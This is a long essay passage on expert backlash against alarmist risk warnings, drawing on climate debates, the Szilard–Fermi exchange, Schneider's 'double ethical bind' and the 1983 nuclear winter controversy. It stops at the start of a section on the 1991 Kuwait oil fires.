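# Expert backlash against alarmist messaging on climate change and nuclear war, and what it implies for AI risk messaging

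## What counts as alarmist, and two ways of being cautious

Alarmist messaging is risk messaging that critics say overstates the size, likelihood or nearness of a danger. The word is an accusation that people who issue warnings rarely accept. Some critics think there is no danger at all. Others have studied the danger for years and agree that it is real, but object to how a colleague, journalist or campaigner has described it. Expert backlash is public criticism of a warning by people with expertise in its subject, whether or not they share its aims.

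TTAPS, a 1983 paper in *Science* known by its five authors' initials, met this kind of backlash after it forecast a "nuclear winter" of severe cold following a nuclear war. Similar backlashes followed over the 1991 Kuwaiti oil fires and a series of climate forecasts. Machine learning researchers now argue about extinction warnings, which are public claims that advanced AI could end or permanently disempower humanity. The older disputes have gone on longer, and in several of them later research addressed the original warning.

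Nerlich (2013), in *Moderation impossible?*, searched major newspapers and found the first use of "alarmist" about climate change in the *Christian Science Monitor* in 1980. The word appeared in a headline in 1989, when the climatologist James Hansen protested in the *Washington Post* that he was not an alarmist. He was answering Patrick Michaels, another climatologist, who had complained of a "climate of fear" in the same paper a month earlier.

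### Backlash and denial

Michaels accepted the greenhouse effect. As Nerlich recounts, he spoke for a group of "contrarians" who thought it beneficial to life on Earth. His position is close to the line between backlash and denial, so a critic's acceptance of the physics is not enough to tell which side they are on.

Researchers who study climate denial define it broadly. In *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021) sorted contrarian claims into five categories: warming is not happening, humans are not causing it, its effects are not bad, solutions will not work, and the science or the scientists are unreliable. Michaels's view belongs in the third category, and an accusation of alarmism belongs in the fifth, with the attacks on scientists. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, calls claims that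 warming is not happening or not human-made "old denial" and the rest "new denial", according to *Mapping Emerging Climate Misinformation Playbooks in the Global South* (2026).

Accusations of alarmism are common in the climate debate. Coan and colleagues trained a classifier and ran it on 255,449 documents published between 1998 and 2020 by 20 conservative think tanks and 33 contrarian blogs. They found that from 2005 the think tanks moved towards accusing climate scientists, advocates, the media and politicians of alarmism, bias and corruption, though they kept attacking models and data. *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech in the United States Congress* (Coan, Malla and colleagues, 2026) found that accusations of climate alarmism in floor speeches spiked in 2009, when Congress was fighting over a cap-and-trade bill.

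Lobbyists and worried climatologists alike call forecasts alarmist, so a reader can learn little about critics from that word alone. Backlash differs from denial in how much the critic accepts, particularly whether he or she grants that the danger is harmful enough to act on. Hulme (2019), a professor of human geography at Cambridge, clearly grants this in *Am I a denier, a human extinction denier?* He writes that "the new condition of climate change is real" and wants more political work on it. He rejects only the claim that it will drive humanity to extinction, for scientific, historical, psychological, political and moral reasons. The test is rough, because a critic can profess concern for tactical reasons, and someone who denies a danger outright may still be right that a particular number is too high.

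### Four charges

Hulme's essay combines several complaints, which is typical. Four complaints recur in these disputes, and evidence that settles one may have no bearing on another.

The simplest charge of alarmism is that a warning is false, judged by the science at the time it was issued. Hulme, for example, argues that neither science nor history gives good grounds for expecting climate change to cause human extinction. For disputes about words rather than figures, Risbey (2008) offers a test in *The new climate discourse*. He took terms that climatologists disagreed about, including "catastrophic", "urgent", "irreversible" and "worse than previously thought", and asked whether the ordinary meaning of each was consistent with the science, inconsistent with it, or ambiguous. On balance he judged them consistent. This test is lenient, because a word like "catastrophic" covers a wide range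 of outcomes and can fit the science while leading readers to think of the worse ones. A warning that gave a catastrophe only a small chance is also not proved false if the catastrophe does not happen.

A warning can mislead even when every sentence in it is true, if it presents the worst case (the most severe outcome the evidence doesn't rule out) as the best estimate (the outcome the evidence makes most likely). To judge whether a warning does this, we need the full range of outcomes with their probabilities, the warning's exact wording ("could" or "will"), and ideally some measure of what readers took away, since a headline writer can cut a careful author's caveats.

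Critics also object that alarming messages demoralise people. The climate scientist Michael Mann makes this argument against "doomism", his word for claims that catastrophe is certain or that it is too late to prevent it. Coan and colleagues' 2026 taxonomy lists "it's too late to fix it" among the arguments for delay, in the same branch as the claim that technology will fix the problem. An accurate forecast might dishearten people and an exaggerated one might rouse them, so testing this objection requires evidence about audiences, preferably from experiments in which comparable groups see different messages and researchers record what people then do as well as what they feel. Hulme asserts that terror produces counterproductive behaviour but cites no such experiment. He quotes a public health researcher, Ed Maibach, who finds the prospect of 3 or 4°C of warming terrifying, but that describes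 a feeling and is not evidence about behaviour.

The remaining charge is that a failed forecast will make people doubt the whole field the next time. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a review written for groups that work on existential risk, lists past error among the things that make an audience suspicious. This is plausible, but the review doesn't measure the effect. Better evidence would be surveys of trust from before and after a prominent failed forecast, or records of officials who discounted a new warning because an earlier one had proved wrong. A fair test would also measure how much trust a field loses when its experts stay quiet and a disaster follows.

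Some objections fit none of these. Hulme fears that talk of emergency will help to legitimise solar climate engineering, which he thinks is dangerous, and temperature data cannot resolve that objection. The risk scholar Ortwin Renn, whose scheme the same review reproduces, distinguishes between conflicts over technical expertise, trust and values, and holds that each needs its own kind of discussion. Experts who mistake a conflict over values for one over expertise can exchange data for years without resolving it.

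### One forecast, three headlines

People can seem to disagree even when they accept all the same numbers. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose that all the scientists who study some future war accept the following forecast of its effect on global temperature.

| Cooling | Probability | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 5% | 1.00°C |
| 5°C | 45% | 2.25°C |
| 1°C | 50% | 0.50°C |

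The most likely outcome, and so the best estimate, is 1°C. The probability-weighted mean is 3.75°C, which is not one of the three outcomes. The worst case is 20°C. Three newspapers could accurately run the headlines "War would most likely cool Earth by 1°C", "Expected cooling from war put at nearly 4°C" and "War could cool Earth by 20°C". Someone who read all three would reasonably conclude that the scientists disagreed about the facts, and the scientist who said 1°C might well call the one who said 20°C an alarmist.

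That accusation would be fair if "could" had become "would", or if readers had no way to learn that 20°C had a 5% chance. The 1°C headline is also flawed, because it omits the 50% chance of 5°C or more.

Which figure matters depends on its use. The 20°C outcome has a probability of only 5%, but it accounts for about 27% of the expected harm (1.00 out of 3.75) if harm is proportional to cooling, and about 63% (20 out of 31.75) if harm rises with the square of the cooling. An expert who keeps returning to the worst case may be thinking about expected harm, while a colleague who sticks to 1°C is thinking about what will probably happen.

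### Szilard, Fermi and the word "conservative"

Physicists had this kind of argument in New York early in 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had just learned that the uranium nucleus splits when it absorbs a neutron. If the splitting released more neutrons, those might split further nuclei in a chain reaction, and a bomb might follow. Szilard wanted physicists to keep the idea from the Germans. He asked Isidor Rabi of Columbia University to raise this with Enrico Fermi, who had thought of the same possibility. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, Fermi said the chance was remote. Rabi asked for a figure, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi objected that 10% was not remote if it meant they might die. He said that if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him a 10% chance of dying, he would take it seriously.

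Both men wanted to be conservative, as Szilard remembered it. AIP's *Wintry Doom* (2022), a chapter in a history of climate science, quotes him as saying that Fermi "thought the conservative thing was to play down the possibility". Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would happen and to take precautions. The story is consistent with their agreeing on the 10%. Only weeks before, in December 1938, Szilard had written to the British Admiralty to withdraw his own patent on a chain reaction, because he could not make it work. Fermi was cautious about claiming more than the evidence showed, while Szilard wanted to be ready for the worst outcome. The historian Lawrence Badash, whom AIP also quotes, remarks that Fermi had a scientific phenomenon in mind while Szilard had moved on to the political consequences.

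Szilard took specific precautions. He wrote to Frédéric Joliot in France to propose that physicists discuss the matter privately and hold back publication. He also borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium, and detected the neutrons with Walter Zinn in one afternoon in March. Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) describes a concerted attempt that spring to restrict knowledge of chain reactions. The attempt broke down when Joliot's group sent its result to *Nature*. Fermi then saw no sense in withholding anything, and the head of the Columbia department decided that everyone should publish.

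The anecdote is popular with people who issue warnings, but it needs some care. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online essay that warns of extinction from AI, says Fermi lost the argument over secrecy, whereas by Szilard's account Fermi got his way in 1939 and the papers were published that April. The account also comes only from Szilard, who gave it long afterwards in interviews that his wife taped. And the chain reaction turned out to be possible, which makes Szilard's kind of caution look better than it would in a case where people took expensive precautions against something that could never have happened.

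Still, the two meanings explain a good deal about later disputes. AIP traces the same split through the debates on nuclear winter and greenhouse warming, in which many people thought it foolish to change policy because of an unlikely-sounding hypothesis, and a few scientists replied that uncertainty was itself a reason to act. Carl Sagan, one of the TTAPS authors, called injury to the atmosphere "an experiment that can be performed once, at most". Scientists usually favour Fermi's kind of caution. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2012) describe restraint as a community norm that leads many scientists to prefer understatement, and Hansen has called the resulting reluctance to state alarming conclusions "scientific reticence". People who hold to that norm can use "alarmist" to mean a breach of professional manners as well as an error of fact.

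### Schneider's double ethical bind

Szilard and Fermi could argue the point out in an office, but a scientist who talks to a reporter gets only a few sentences. Stephen Schneider, a Stanford climatologist, gave the best-known statement of this difficulty in a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine. As scientists, he said, he and his colleagues had to tell the whole truth, with "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". As human beings, they also wanted to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, which required public support and therefore media coverage. So they had "to offer up scary scenarios", make simplified and dramatic statements, and say little about their doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. Each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and he added, "I hope that means being both."

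Opponents quoted the middle of the passage and left out the end. In March 1996 the economist Julian Simon, writing in *APS News*, the newspaper of the American Physical Society, quoted Schneider as saying that scientists should "consider stretching the truth". Schneider had never said this, and Simon admitted the mistake to the editor after the issue was printed. In a published reply, Schneider gave the whole passage and marked what Simon had used and what Simon had added. He wrote that even the supposedly correct version misrepresented him, because Simon, like most who quoted it, left out the last line and the phrase "double ethical bind". People kept using the shortened form after the correction. John Q (2005), in *Google and the quote doctors*, traced one version, with exactly the same omissions, from a *Guardian* column to an article by the sociologist Frank Furedi. He noted that people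 who accused Schneider of dropping caveats for effect had done the same when quoting him.

The full text shows that Schneider did not say the invented sentence, but it does not settle the complaint. Several commenters on John Q's post had the whole passage in front of them and still thought it permitted shading the truth. One of them, a forensic scientist who accepted that the climate was warming, said he would not have objected if Schneider had called exaggeration a temptation to resist. He also thought the remark had helped deniers, which is the credibility charge again, applied to a statement about how to communicate. The problem is the word "balance", which suggests that a scientist may give up some honesty to be more effective. In 1996 Schneider offered a milder reading, in which being honest meant covering all the caveats, being effective meant presenting all the plausible threats,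 and a soundbite had no room for either. That reading fits an interview about the media, but it fits less well with the words about making "little mention of any doubts".

Schneider's practical advice is easier to assess, and it drew much less attention. He told scientists to find metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to back up their short statements with longer ones, from editorials to books, that included the caveats. He asked them to say which of their probabilities were objective and which were subjective. He also wanted them to separate the scientific questions, "what can happen" and "what are the odds", from "what to do", which is a choice about values. In the hypothetical forecast of cooling after a war, a scientist following this advice would give the 20°C and the 5% in the same sentence, and argue for or against disarmament in a different one.

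## The nuclear winter warning of 1983 and the reaction to it

The nuclear winter warning grew out of research on the ozone layer. In 1982 the editors of *Ambio*, a Swedish environmental journal, were planning an issue on nuclear war and asked the Dutch scientist Paul Crutzen to write about its effects on the atmosphere. Brian Martin recounts what followed in a 1988 study of the dispute that draws on the sociology of science. Crutzen and an American colleague, John Birks, found that a war would do less harm to the ozone layer than scientists had feared in the 1970s, because the superpowers were replacing their largest bombs with greater numbers of small ones. During this work they also considered smoke from fires. Their quick calculations suggested that it could block enough sunlight to produce "twilight at noon", but they did not estimate how cold it would get.

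Members of the TTAPS group had studied asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions and Martian dust storms, according to Physics Today. Pollack, Toon and Sagan had used measurements from Mariner 9, which reached Mars during a dust storm in 1971, to work out how much the ground cools when there is dust in the air. They applied the method to volcanic eruptions on Earth, and by Sagan's account the results agreed well with the record. They then joined Turco, who had worked on the effects of nuclear weapons for years, and applied the method to nuclear explosions.

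### From bombs to temperatures

TTAPS had to estimate a chain of quantities, starting with the war itself, and an error in any of them would carry through to the final result. *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (Sagan, 1983), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, set out the assumptions behind five of the several dozen wars they modelled. The baseline war had 10,400 explosions with a total yield of 5,000 megatons (one megaton equals a million tons of TNT). Explosions at ground level, the kind that destroys missile silos, made up 57% of the yield. Urban and industrial targets received 20% of it.

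Next came the fires. The calculation is a multiplication:

smoke = area burned × fuel burned per unit of area × fraction of that fuel that becomes smoke

In the baseline war, 12,000 square kilometres of inner cities burn. They lose 10 grams of material per square centimetre, and 1.1% of it rises as smoke, giving about 13 million tonnes. Another 230,000 square kilometres of suburbs burn. They lose 1.5 grams per square centimetre, and 3.6% of it rises as smoke, giving about 124 million tonnes. The suburbs therefore produce nine-tenths of the urban smoke, and the total of 137 million tonnes is not far above the 100 million that Sagan gave as the rough threshold for severe effects. *Nuclear Winter*, a hostile 1985 critique in the American magazine *Reason*, gives 225 million tons for the baseline, presumably because it includes forest fires.

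The height of the smoke matters as much as the amount. Rain soon clears smoke from the lower atmosphere, but smoke that rises into the upper atmosphere, a process called lofting, stays above the rain. TTAPS assumed that 5% of the urban fires would become firestorms, intense fires with powerful updrafts, and would send smoke as high as 19 kilometres. It also assumed that all the smoke and dust would be spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere from the start of the war.

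Soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, while the ground underneath goes dark and continues to lose heat to space as infrared radiation. In the baseline war, daylight fell to a few per cent of normal, a level at which many plants can barely survive. Land temperatures fell far below freezing within weeks, though accounts of the exact figure differ. Sagan (1983) gave −25°C in *Nuclear Winter*, his article for the Sunday supplement *Parade*. Reason's figure is −23°C after three weeks, with about three months below freezing. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) gave −20°C after a month in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, a history from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The abstract of the scientific paper, *Nuclear winter*, gives a range of −15 to −25°C for many wars of several thousand megatons. These figures are all temperatures, whereas Turco, Toon and colleagues (1990),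 in *Climate and Smoke*, described the original result as a cooling of 30 to 35°C in continental interiors.

All of this came from a model with only one dimension, height. It used a year's average sunlight and treated land and ocean separately, so no wind could carry warmth inland from the sea. Sagan acknowledged this in *Foreign Affairs*. He estimated that atmospheric circulation might reduce the cooling by about 30%, for example from 40°C to 30°C, but left this correction out "to provide a small margin of safety".

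That is an openly stated worst-case choice. However, Sagan also left out effects that would have made the forecast worse. For example, a hot layer of smoke over cold ground would make the air very stable, so the particles would sink more slowly than the model assumed. Some omissions made the forecast too severe and others made it too mild, and nobody in 1983 could say which had the larger effect. Martin complains that the land temperatures appeared in the abstract and tables, while the moderating effect of the oceans appeared only in the body of the paper, where most readers missed it.

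### The 100-megaton war

The most startling result was for a much smaller war. Sagan wrote in *Parade* that "a mere 100 megatons", less than 1% of the world's arsenals, could bring on cold and dark almost as severe as in the baseline war. Readers could easily picture 100 one-megaton bombs, and Martin says that people often took the figure to mean 100 bombs on 100 cities. The table in *Foreign Affairs* gave the number of bombs, but the *Parade* article did not.

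| War | Total yield (megatons) | Explosions | Yield on urban or industrial targets (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5,000 | 10,400 | 1,000 |
| Cities only | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| "Severe" | 10,000 | 16,160 | 1,500 |

The small war required 1,000 bombs, each about eight times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, on the centres of 100 cities. That was about 2% of the superpowers' nearly 50,000 warheads, and over 5% of their 18,000 strategic ones.

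The choice of targets explains much of the result. According to Reason, the baseline war had about 2,000 explosions over cities. The 100-megaton war therefore had half as many, with only a fiftieth of the total yield. TTAPS also assumed that 3.3% of the burned inner-city material became smoke in the smaller war, three times the baseline fraction. Martin doubts that any military planner would use 100 megatons this way, and thinks that a realistic attack of that size would burn few cities and cause little cooling. He adds that the results would have looked much more sensitive to targeting if TTAPS had chosen wars that produced a wider range of smoke amounts.

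The calculation did support the important conclusion that burning cities matter more than total megatonnage, but not the simpler message that any 100-megaton war would cause a nuclear winter. *Parade* made it easy for readers to take away the simpler message by adding that the threshold for nuclear winter "is very low".

### Publicity before publication

Almost 100 scientists examined the results at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 22 to 26 April 1983. Michael MacCracken, who worked on the same problem at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, told Martin that the draft had used a baseline of 10,000 megatons. After receiving the reviewers' comments, TTAPS corrected a factor-of-two error in the smoke density and halved the size of the war. These changes cancelled out, so the forecast stayed the same. This could look like an attempt to protect the forecast, but the new baseline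 was not unusual, since several earlier studies of nuclear war had used 5,000 to 7,000 megatons.

In the same month the organisers of a public conference hired a public relations agency, Porter & Novelli, for a campaign that eventually cost $100,000. Reason took these details from an interview the agency's chairman gave to a newsletter for science writers. Sagan's article appeared on 30 October in *Parade*, which had a circulation of 30 million. The conference opened in Washington the next day, with a television link to scientists in Moscow. *Science* did not publish the TTAPS paper until 23 December, so most scientists could not check the assumptions for nearly eight weeks after newspaper readers had the conclusions.

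Reason called this order of events very unusual and compared it to stock-market manipulation. Sagan could cite the April meeting and half a dozen calculations by others that he said confirmed the result. These were real safeguards, but a meeting of invited reviewers did not replace letting every critic read the paper before the press conference.

The Washington organisers wanted to discuss only science, because they thought talk of strategy would weaken the scientific message. But the campaigner Ralph Nader asked Sagan whether a country that launched a successful first strike would be inviting its own destruction. Sagan replied that this was a policy question that he did not want to discuss at length. When Nader pressed him, Sagan said there was an excellent chance that the attacker would have "committed suicide", even if the victim never fired back.

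### Extinction and the warhead threshold

*Parade* readers also learned that there "seems to be a real possibility of the extinction of the human species". The scientific support for this came from a companion paper in the same issue of *Science*, by the ecologist Paul Ehrlich and 19 others, including Sagan and the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Ernst Mayr. Ehrlich's group worked mainly from the "severe" war of 10,000 megatons, explaining that decision-makers should know the possible effects of the wars most likely to cause long-term damage.

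Martin criticizes this paper more harshly than he does TTAPS. He says that Ehrlich's group applied the temperatures calculated for land to the whole globe, and warned of ultraviolet radiation after the smoke cleared without mentioning that smaller warheads had made ozone loss a lesser threat. He also says they described food shortages without considering that people in rich countries could eat grain instead of feeding it to animals. They raised extinction only in the summary and conclusion, he says, and never explained how everyone would die. Martin offers Tasmania as a counterexample, because it lies far to the south, where the cold would be milder, and has many sheep and hydroelectric power for heating.

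None of this shows that extinction was impossible, and Ehrlich's group said only that it might happen. But even that claim needs an argument, and on Martin's reading the paper had only a list of hazards. Sagan had written in *Foreign Affairs* that "apocalyptic predictions require, to be taken seriously, higher standards of evidence" than other predictions. He also remarked that some policymakers dismissed talk of human extinction as "alarmist or, worse, irrelevant". In *Parade*, however, he asked whether, with billions of lives at stake, it was conservative to assume that things would turn out better than the calculations, or worse. This was Szilard's kind of caution, and it is hard to reconcile with the higher standard of evidence that Sagan asked for in *Foreign Affairs*.

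In the *Foreign Affairs* article, Sagan described "a very rough threshold" for severe effects, at a few hundred nuclear explosions over cities or 2,000 to 3,000 large explosions at ground level. He wanted the nuclear powers to reduce their arsenals until they could not cross it. Scouras and colleagues report that he put the safe level between 500 and 2,000 warheads worldwide. He called it "elementary planetary hygiene" to make the catastrophe impossible, whatever leaders and machines did.

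His proposal depended heavily on the threshold, because disarmament has a natural target if climate damage sets in suddenly above a certain amount of smoke. If damage increases gradually, fewer warheads are still safer, but no particular number is an obvious target. Martin notes that a sharp threshold was convenient for policy, and that later researchers, including Thompson and Schneider, rejected or qualified the idea.

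### Technical objections

Critics disputed every step of the argument. In March 1984 John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, published a comment in the journal titled "Nuclear winter not yet established". In August *Nature* carried "Is the 'nuclear winter' real?" by the physicist S. Fred Singer and a longer article by Edward Teller, a leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb. In Martin's summary, the critics objected that the models did not properly allow for soot particles clumping together, rain washing them out, or gaps in the cloud during the first few weeks.

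The gaps matter because the light that gets through smoke falls exponentially with optical depth. A layer with optical depth τ lets through a fraction of roughly e<sup>−τ</sup>, so an even layer with τ = 3 lets through 5%. If the same quantity of smoke is patchy, with τ = 5 over half the sky and τ = 1 over the other half, the average is (0.7% + 36.8%) ÷ 2, or about 19%, nearly four times as much. A given quantity of smoke blocks the most light when it is spread evenly, which is why Reason called the assumption of uniformity equivalent to a worst case.

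The same formula makes the quantity of smoke critical. Reason cited the Defense Nuclear Agency, a Pentagon body, and Cresson Kearny of Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the view that TTAPS had overestimated the smoke by a factor of ten. Correcting for that would lower τ from 3 to 0.3, and about 74% of the light would reach the ground. Craig Chandler, a forest fire specialist, thought the figure for wildfires alone was at least double what it should have been, because northern forests hardly burn for much of the year.

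Teller doubted that smoke in the lower atmosphere could last for weeks or months, mainly because evaporation and rain renew all the water in the atmosphere in about a week. By Reason's figures, the atmosphere holds about 10,000 times as much water as the baseline war would produce smoke. At Livermore, the physicist Joyce Penner simulated a one-megaton explosion and found that half the smoke soon fell from the stratosphere to levels where rain could clear it, while the rest had almost three times the moisture needed to produce its own rain.

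Several of these objections were good, and TTAPS and their allies answered some of them. Critics who compared the war to large volcanic eruptions, which had cooled the Earth only slightly, had overlooked that soot absorbs much more sunlight than volcanic dust. Sagan had already pointed out that TTAPS assumed that rain could remove particles from the entire lower atmosphere, although the upper part of that layer might be too dry for rain.

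Curt Covey, Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson tested the complaint about the one-dimensional model by putting a thick layer of smoke into a three-dimensional model that included winds and circulation. They reported the results in 1984 in *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war*. Temperatures in the middle of continents could still drop well below freezing within days, in any season, so the cold was not simply a result of leaving out the wind. However, they assumed the smoke would stay in place for one to three weeks, so they had not tested whether rain would remove it first.

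Martin notes that the critics never built their own climate models. Their criticism of other people's models was useful, but it left them without a rival forecast that anyone could check. Some of the disputed quantities could be measured. Science Musings (1986), a newspaper column, describes how researchers from the Forest Service, NASA and the Defense Department burned 600 acres of the Angeles National Forest in California and flew aircraft through the smoke to see how much sunlight it blocked.

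### Accusations about motive

Other critics attacked the scientists' honesty, a complaint that a better climate model would not have answered. The climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in *Nature* in 1986 that the subject had "become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called nuclear winter the worst example he could remember of misrepresenting science to the public. Both remarks appear in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a post on a critic's blog.

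Russell Seitz, an associate of Harvard's Center for International Affairs, made both kinds of attack in a 1986 article for *The National Interest*, a foreign policy journal. He criticised the model's assumptions as "worst-case analysis run amok", claimed that TTAPS had sidestepped peer review, and argued that supporters of the peace movement had advertised "mere conjecture as hard fact". The *Wall Street Journal* ran a version of the article. Seitz also quoted eminent physicists who had privately scorned the theory.

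Martin wrote to the physicists to ask whether Seitz had quoted them correctly. Freeman Dyson, quoted as calling the TTAPS study "an absolutely atrocious piece of science", answered that he did not believe he had said it but could not prove it. Richard Feynman could not remember. Jonathan Katz confirmed that he had called nuclear winter "humbug". According to Seitz, Victor Weisskopf had said that the science was terrible but perhaps the psychology was good. Weisskopf did not remember this, but told Martin that he might have called the science "unreliable". He thought nuclear winter unproven but "rather plausible". The physicists' opinions were therefore milder than Seitz's article suggested, but less favourable than TTAPS implied when they told the *Wall Street Journal* that Weisskopf forcefully denied the remark. Sagan thanked Dyson, Rathjens, Teller and Weisskopf, among many others, for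 discussing or reviewing his *Foreign Affairs* article, so TTAPS had at least sought out people who might disagree.

TTAPS defended the peer review of their work and cited later studies that agreed with them. They also attacked Seitz's credentials. Turco wrote that Seitz was "actually a stock investment consultant" who dabbled in atmospheric physics and had not been the main author of any peer-reviewed work. Martin found this inaccurate on several points. Seitz held a Harvard appointment at the time, had been director of technology assessment at the investment firm where he used to work, and had published peer-reviewed research as principal author. The group contrasted his record with their own and mentioned their Leo Szilard prize from the American Physical Society. They did not discuss whether their politics had influenced the work. Martin thinks they could hardly have done so, because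 their public authority depended on people seeing the science as separate from politics.

Many of the critics had commitments of their own. Teller supported preparing to fight a nuclear war as a way to prevent one. Seitz wanted to preserve American military strength against the Soviet Union. Singer had earlier produced calculations that undercut fears about supersonic aircraft and ozone, and Maddox had written a book against environmental pessimism, *The Doomsday Syndrome*. *Reason* magazine argued that the science was weak and also that, if nuclear winter was real, it strengthened the case for neutron bombs and missile defence. According to AIP's history, most critics of the early models opposed nuclear disarmament.

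Those who warned of nuclear winter were no more neutral than their critics. According to AIP's history, TTAPS announced their results with the explicit aim of promoting arms control, and Ehrlich had been warning of environmental disaster since *The Population Bomb*. Martin points out that nearly all the participants who had been in earlier environmental disputes kept the position they had taken then, either that nature is fragile or that it is resilient. He does not think this makes anybody wrong. Their views have no bearing on whether rain washes out soot, but they are a reason to look harder at how each participant chose assumptions.

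### Nuclear autumn

The most influential revision came from Thompson and Schneider (1986), who had worked on the problem almost from the start and could not be accused of wanting to dismiss the danger. In *Nuclear winter reappraised*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, where Sagan had made his case, they concluded that the likely effects were milder than TTAPS had calculated. They preferred the name "nuclear autumn". AIP's history summarises their view as a "ruinous" nuclear fall rather than an apocalyptic winter.

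This weakened two of Sagan's claims. His argument for a specific number of warheads depended on a sharp threshold, which Thompson and Schneider did not accept. The case for extinction, already weak, had relied on the most extreme cold. The forecast that nuclear war could seriously damage the climate still held.

Critics often treated the article as a refutation. Seitz cited it as scientific support for his claim that the nuclear winter theory had collapsed, and the word "autumn" probably helped him, since most people find autumn pleasant. Schneider objected in a letter to the *Wall Street Journal* in November 1986. He and Thompson did not think a milder forecast required them to abandon the basic points about nuclear winter. In February 1987, an international scientific workshop in Bangkok on the environmental effects of nuclear war issued a statement titled "Severe global-scale nuclear war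 effects reaffirmed".

They could hold this position because a war could cool the continents by much less than 30°C and still destroy harvests. Sagan had noted that a cooling of 1°C would nearly end wheat growing in Canada, and that 12 to 15°C would eliminate wheat and corn in the United States. Reports from the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment, an international body, had concluded that more people might die in countries outside the war than in those fighting it, mainly from hunger. Judged by hunger, the difference between winter and autumn was smaller than the names suggest. It was large when it came to whether anyone would survive, the question that the publicity of 1983 had put before the public. Schneider was right that his result did not refute nuclear winter in general, but the critics were also right that it undercut the version most people had heard.

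### What each side set out to prove

Martin attributes much of the quarrel to the two sides' different aims. TTAPS and Ehrlich's group wanted to show that the worst could happen. Critics wanted to know what was most likely, and expected the proponents to show with a high degree of certainty that a nuclear winter would follow. Each side's methods suited its aim. Someone trying to establish a possibility looks for wars that would produce it, while someone who demands a likely outcome can win the argument by pointing to uncertainties, without making a forecast.

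This fits Ehrlich's group well, since they said why they had chosen a severe case, but it fits TTAPS less well. Sagan wrote that their "nominal" cases, which included the 100-megaton war, used the most probable values for uncertain quantities. *Nuclear Winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1983), the paper in *Science*, called its results "necessarily imprecise", but said in its abstract that the "most probable first-order effects are serious". TTAPS gave what they considered a best estimate of the physical effects of a war that their critics thought nobody would fight. Readers needed to know both how likely the cold was after such a war and how likely the war was, and TTAPS estimated only the first. Few people on either side distinguished between the two in public.

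Martin also questions both sides' assumption that the case for disarmament depends on how terrible a nuclear war would be. Blast, heat and fallout were surely enough reason to avoid one. He calls the argument about climate a diversion in some ways, because scientists were disputing the behaviour of soot when their actual disagreement was about military policy.

### The government response and the loss of interest

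The US government took the subject seriously for a few years. Congress held hearings on the consequences of nuclear war in September 1982, after Crutzen and Birks published, and on nuclear winter in 1984 and 1985. It required the Defense Department to review the science and its implications, then asked for the review again in 1986. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported on the uncertainties the same year. The Defense Nuclear Agency, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation funded much of the new research. Scouras and colleagues count eleven comprehensive studies over eight years, by more than 25 researchers in the United States, the Soviet Union, West Germany and Australia.

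Policy hardly changed. The Defense Department concluded in 1985 that the possible climate effects "only strengthen the basic imperative" of preventing nuclear war, and that the way to do so was to keep deterrence strong. President Reagan used nuclear winter to justify his missile defence programme. The Australian government argued that the country would gain nothing by removing American bases, since everyone would suffer in a nuclear winter. Governments in poorer countries cited nuclear winter as a reason for disarmament, which they had been demanding since the 1960s.

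The Soviet Union officially regarded nuclear winter as proven. Leon Gouré, an American specialist on Soviet policy, told Congress in 1984 that Soviet sources drew only one conclusion from it, that the United States should accept all Soviet arms control proposals. He saw no public sign that nuclear winter had changed Soviet strategy or civil defence. American officials suspected propaganda, and the Defense Nuclear Agency sponsored a further report, *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986* (Goure 1986). Some nuclear winter scientists have claimed that their work helped end the Cold War or reduce the arsenals, but Scouras and colleagues find no definitive evidence for this.

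Interest then faded. Scouras and colleagues found that publications peaked shortly after 1983, fell to one or two a year by 1987, and practically stopped by 1994, until a revival in 2007. They consider four explanations and give most weight to the end of the Cold War, which made a large nuclear war seem remote. That fits the lack of publications after 1994 better than the earlier decline, because in 1987 the superpowers still faced each other with huge arsenals. Sagan's 1991 forecast about the Kuwait oil fires also came too late to have started the decline. Publications are only a rough measure of government interest, but fear of war rose again in the 2000s without bringing back the hearings and official reviews of the 1980s.

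Another explanation is that nobody found a policy that officials would accept. Deep cuts to arsenals would have required agreement from every nuclear state and a reliable way to detect cheating. Planners could have avoided targeting cities, but some officials thought existing plans already limited unwanted damage. A few people even reasoned that nuclear winter strengthened deterrence, so policy did not need to change.

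Scientific doubt made it easier to do nothing. Studies still disagreed widely through the 1980s, and no one could test the whole sequence from explosion to cold weather. But governments were losing interest even though improved models from the early 1990s still predicted average cooling over land of 10 to 20°C. Scouras and colleagues suggest that some people questioned the science because they disliked what it seemed to require of them.

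Their remaining explanation is that nuclear winter was political from the beginning. Sagan's forecasts matched the disarmament views already associated with him, which gave officials an excuse to ignore him. How much this mattered is hard to measure. The publicity that made him look partisan also helped bring the subject before Congress, and officials might have felt no pressure to respond to a quieter campaign. In 1988, Martin had doubted that the science would ever drive military policy. Peace campaigners already believed that a nuclear war would kill almost everyone, and armed forces had institutional reasons for keeping their weapons that a climate model was unlikely to change.

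## The Kuwait oil fires of 1991

Nobody could test the nuclear winter forecast without a nuclear war, but in January 1991 Carl Sagan, Richard Turco and others made a related forecast that was tested within months. Iraq had invaded Kuwait the previous August and was threatening to burn Kuwaiti oil wells if an American-led coalition attacked.

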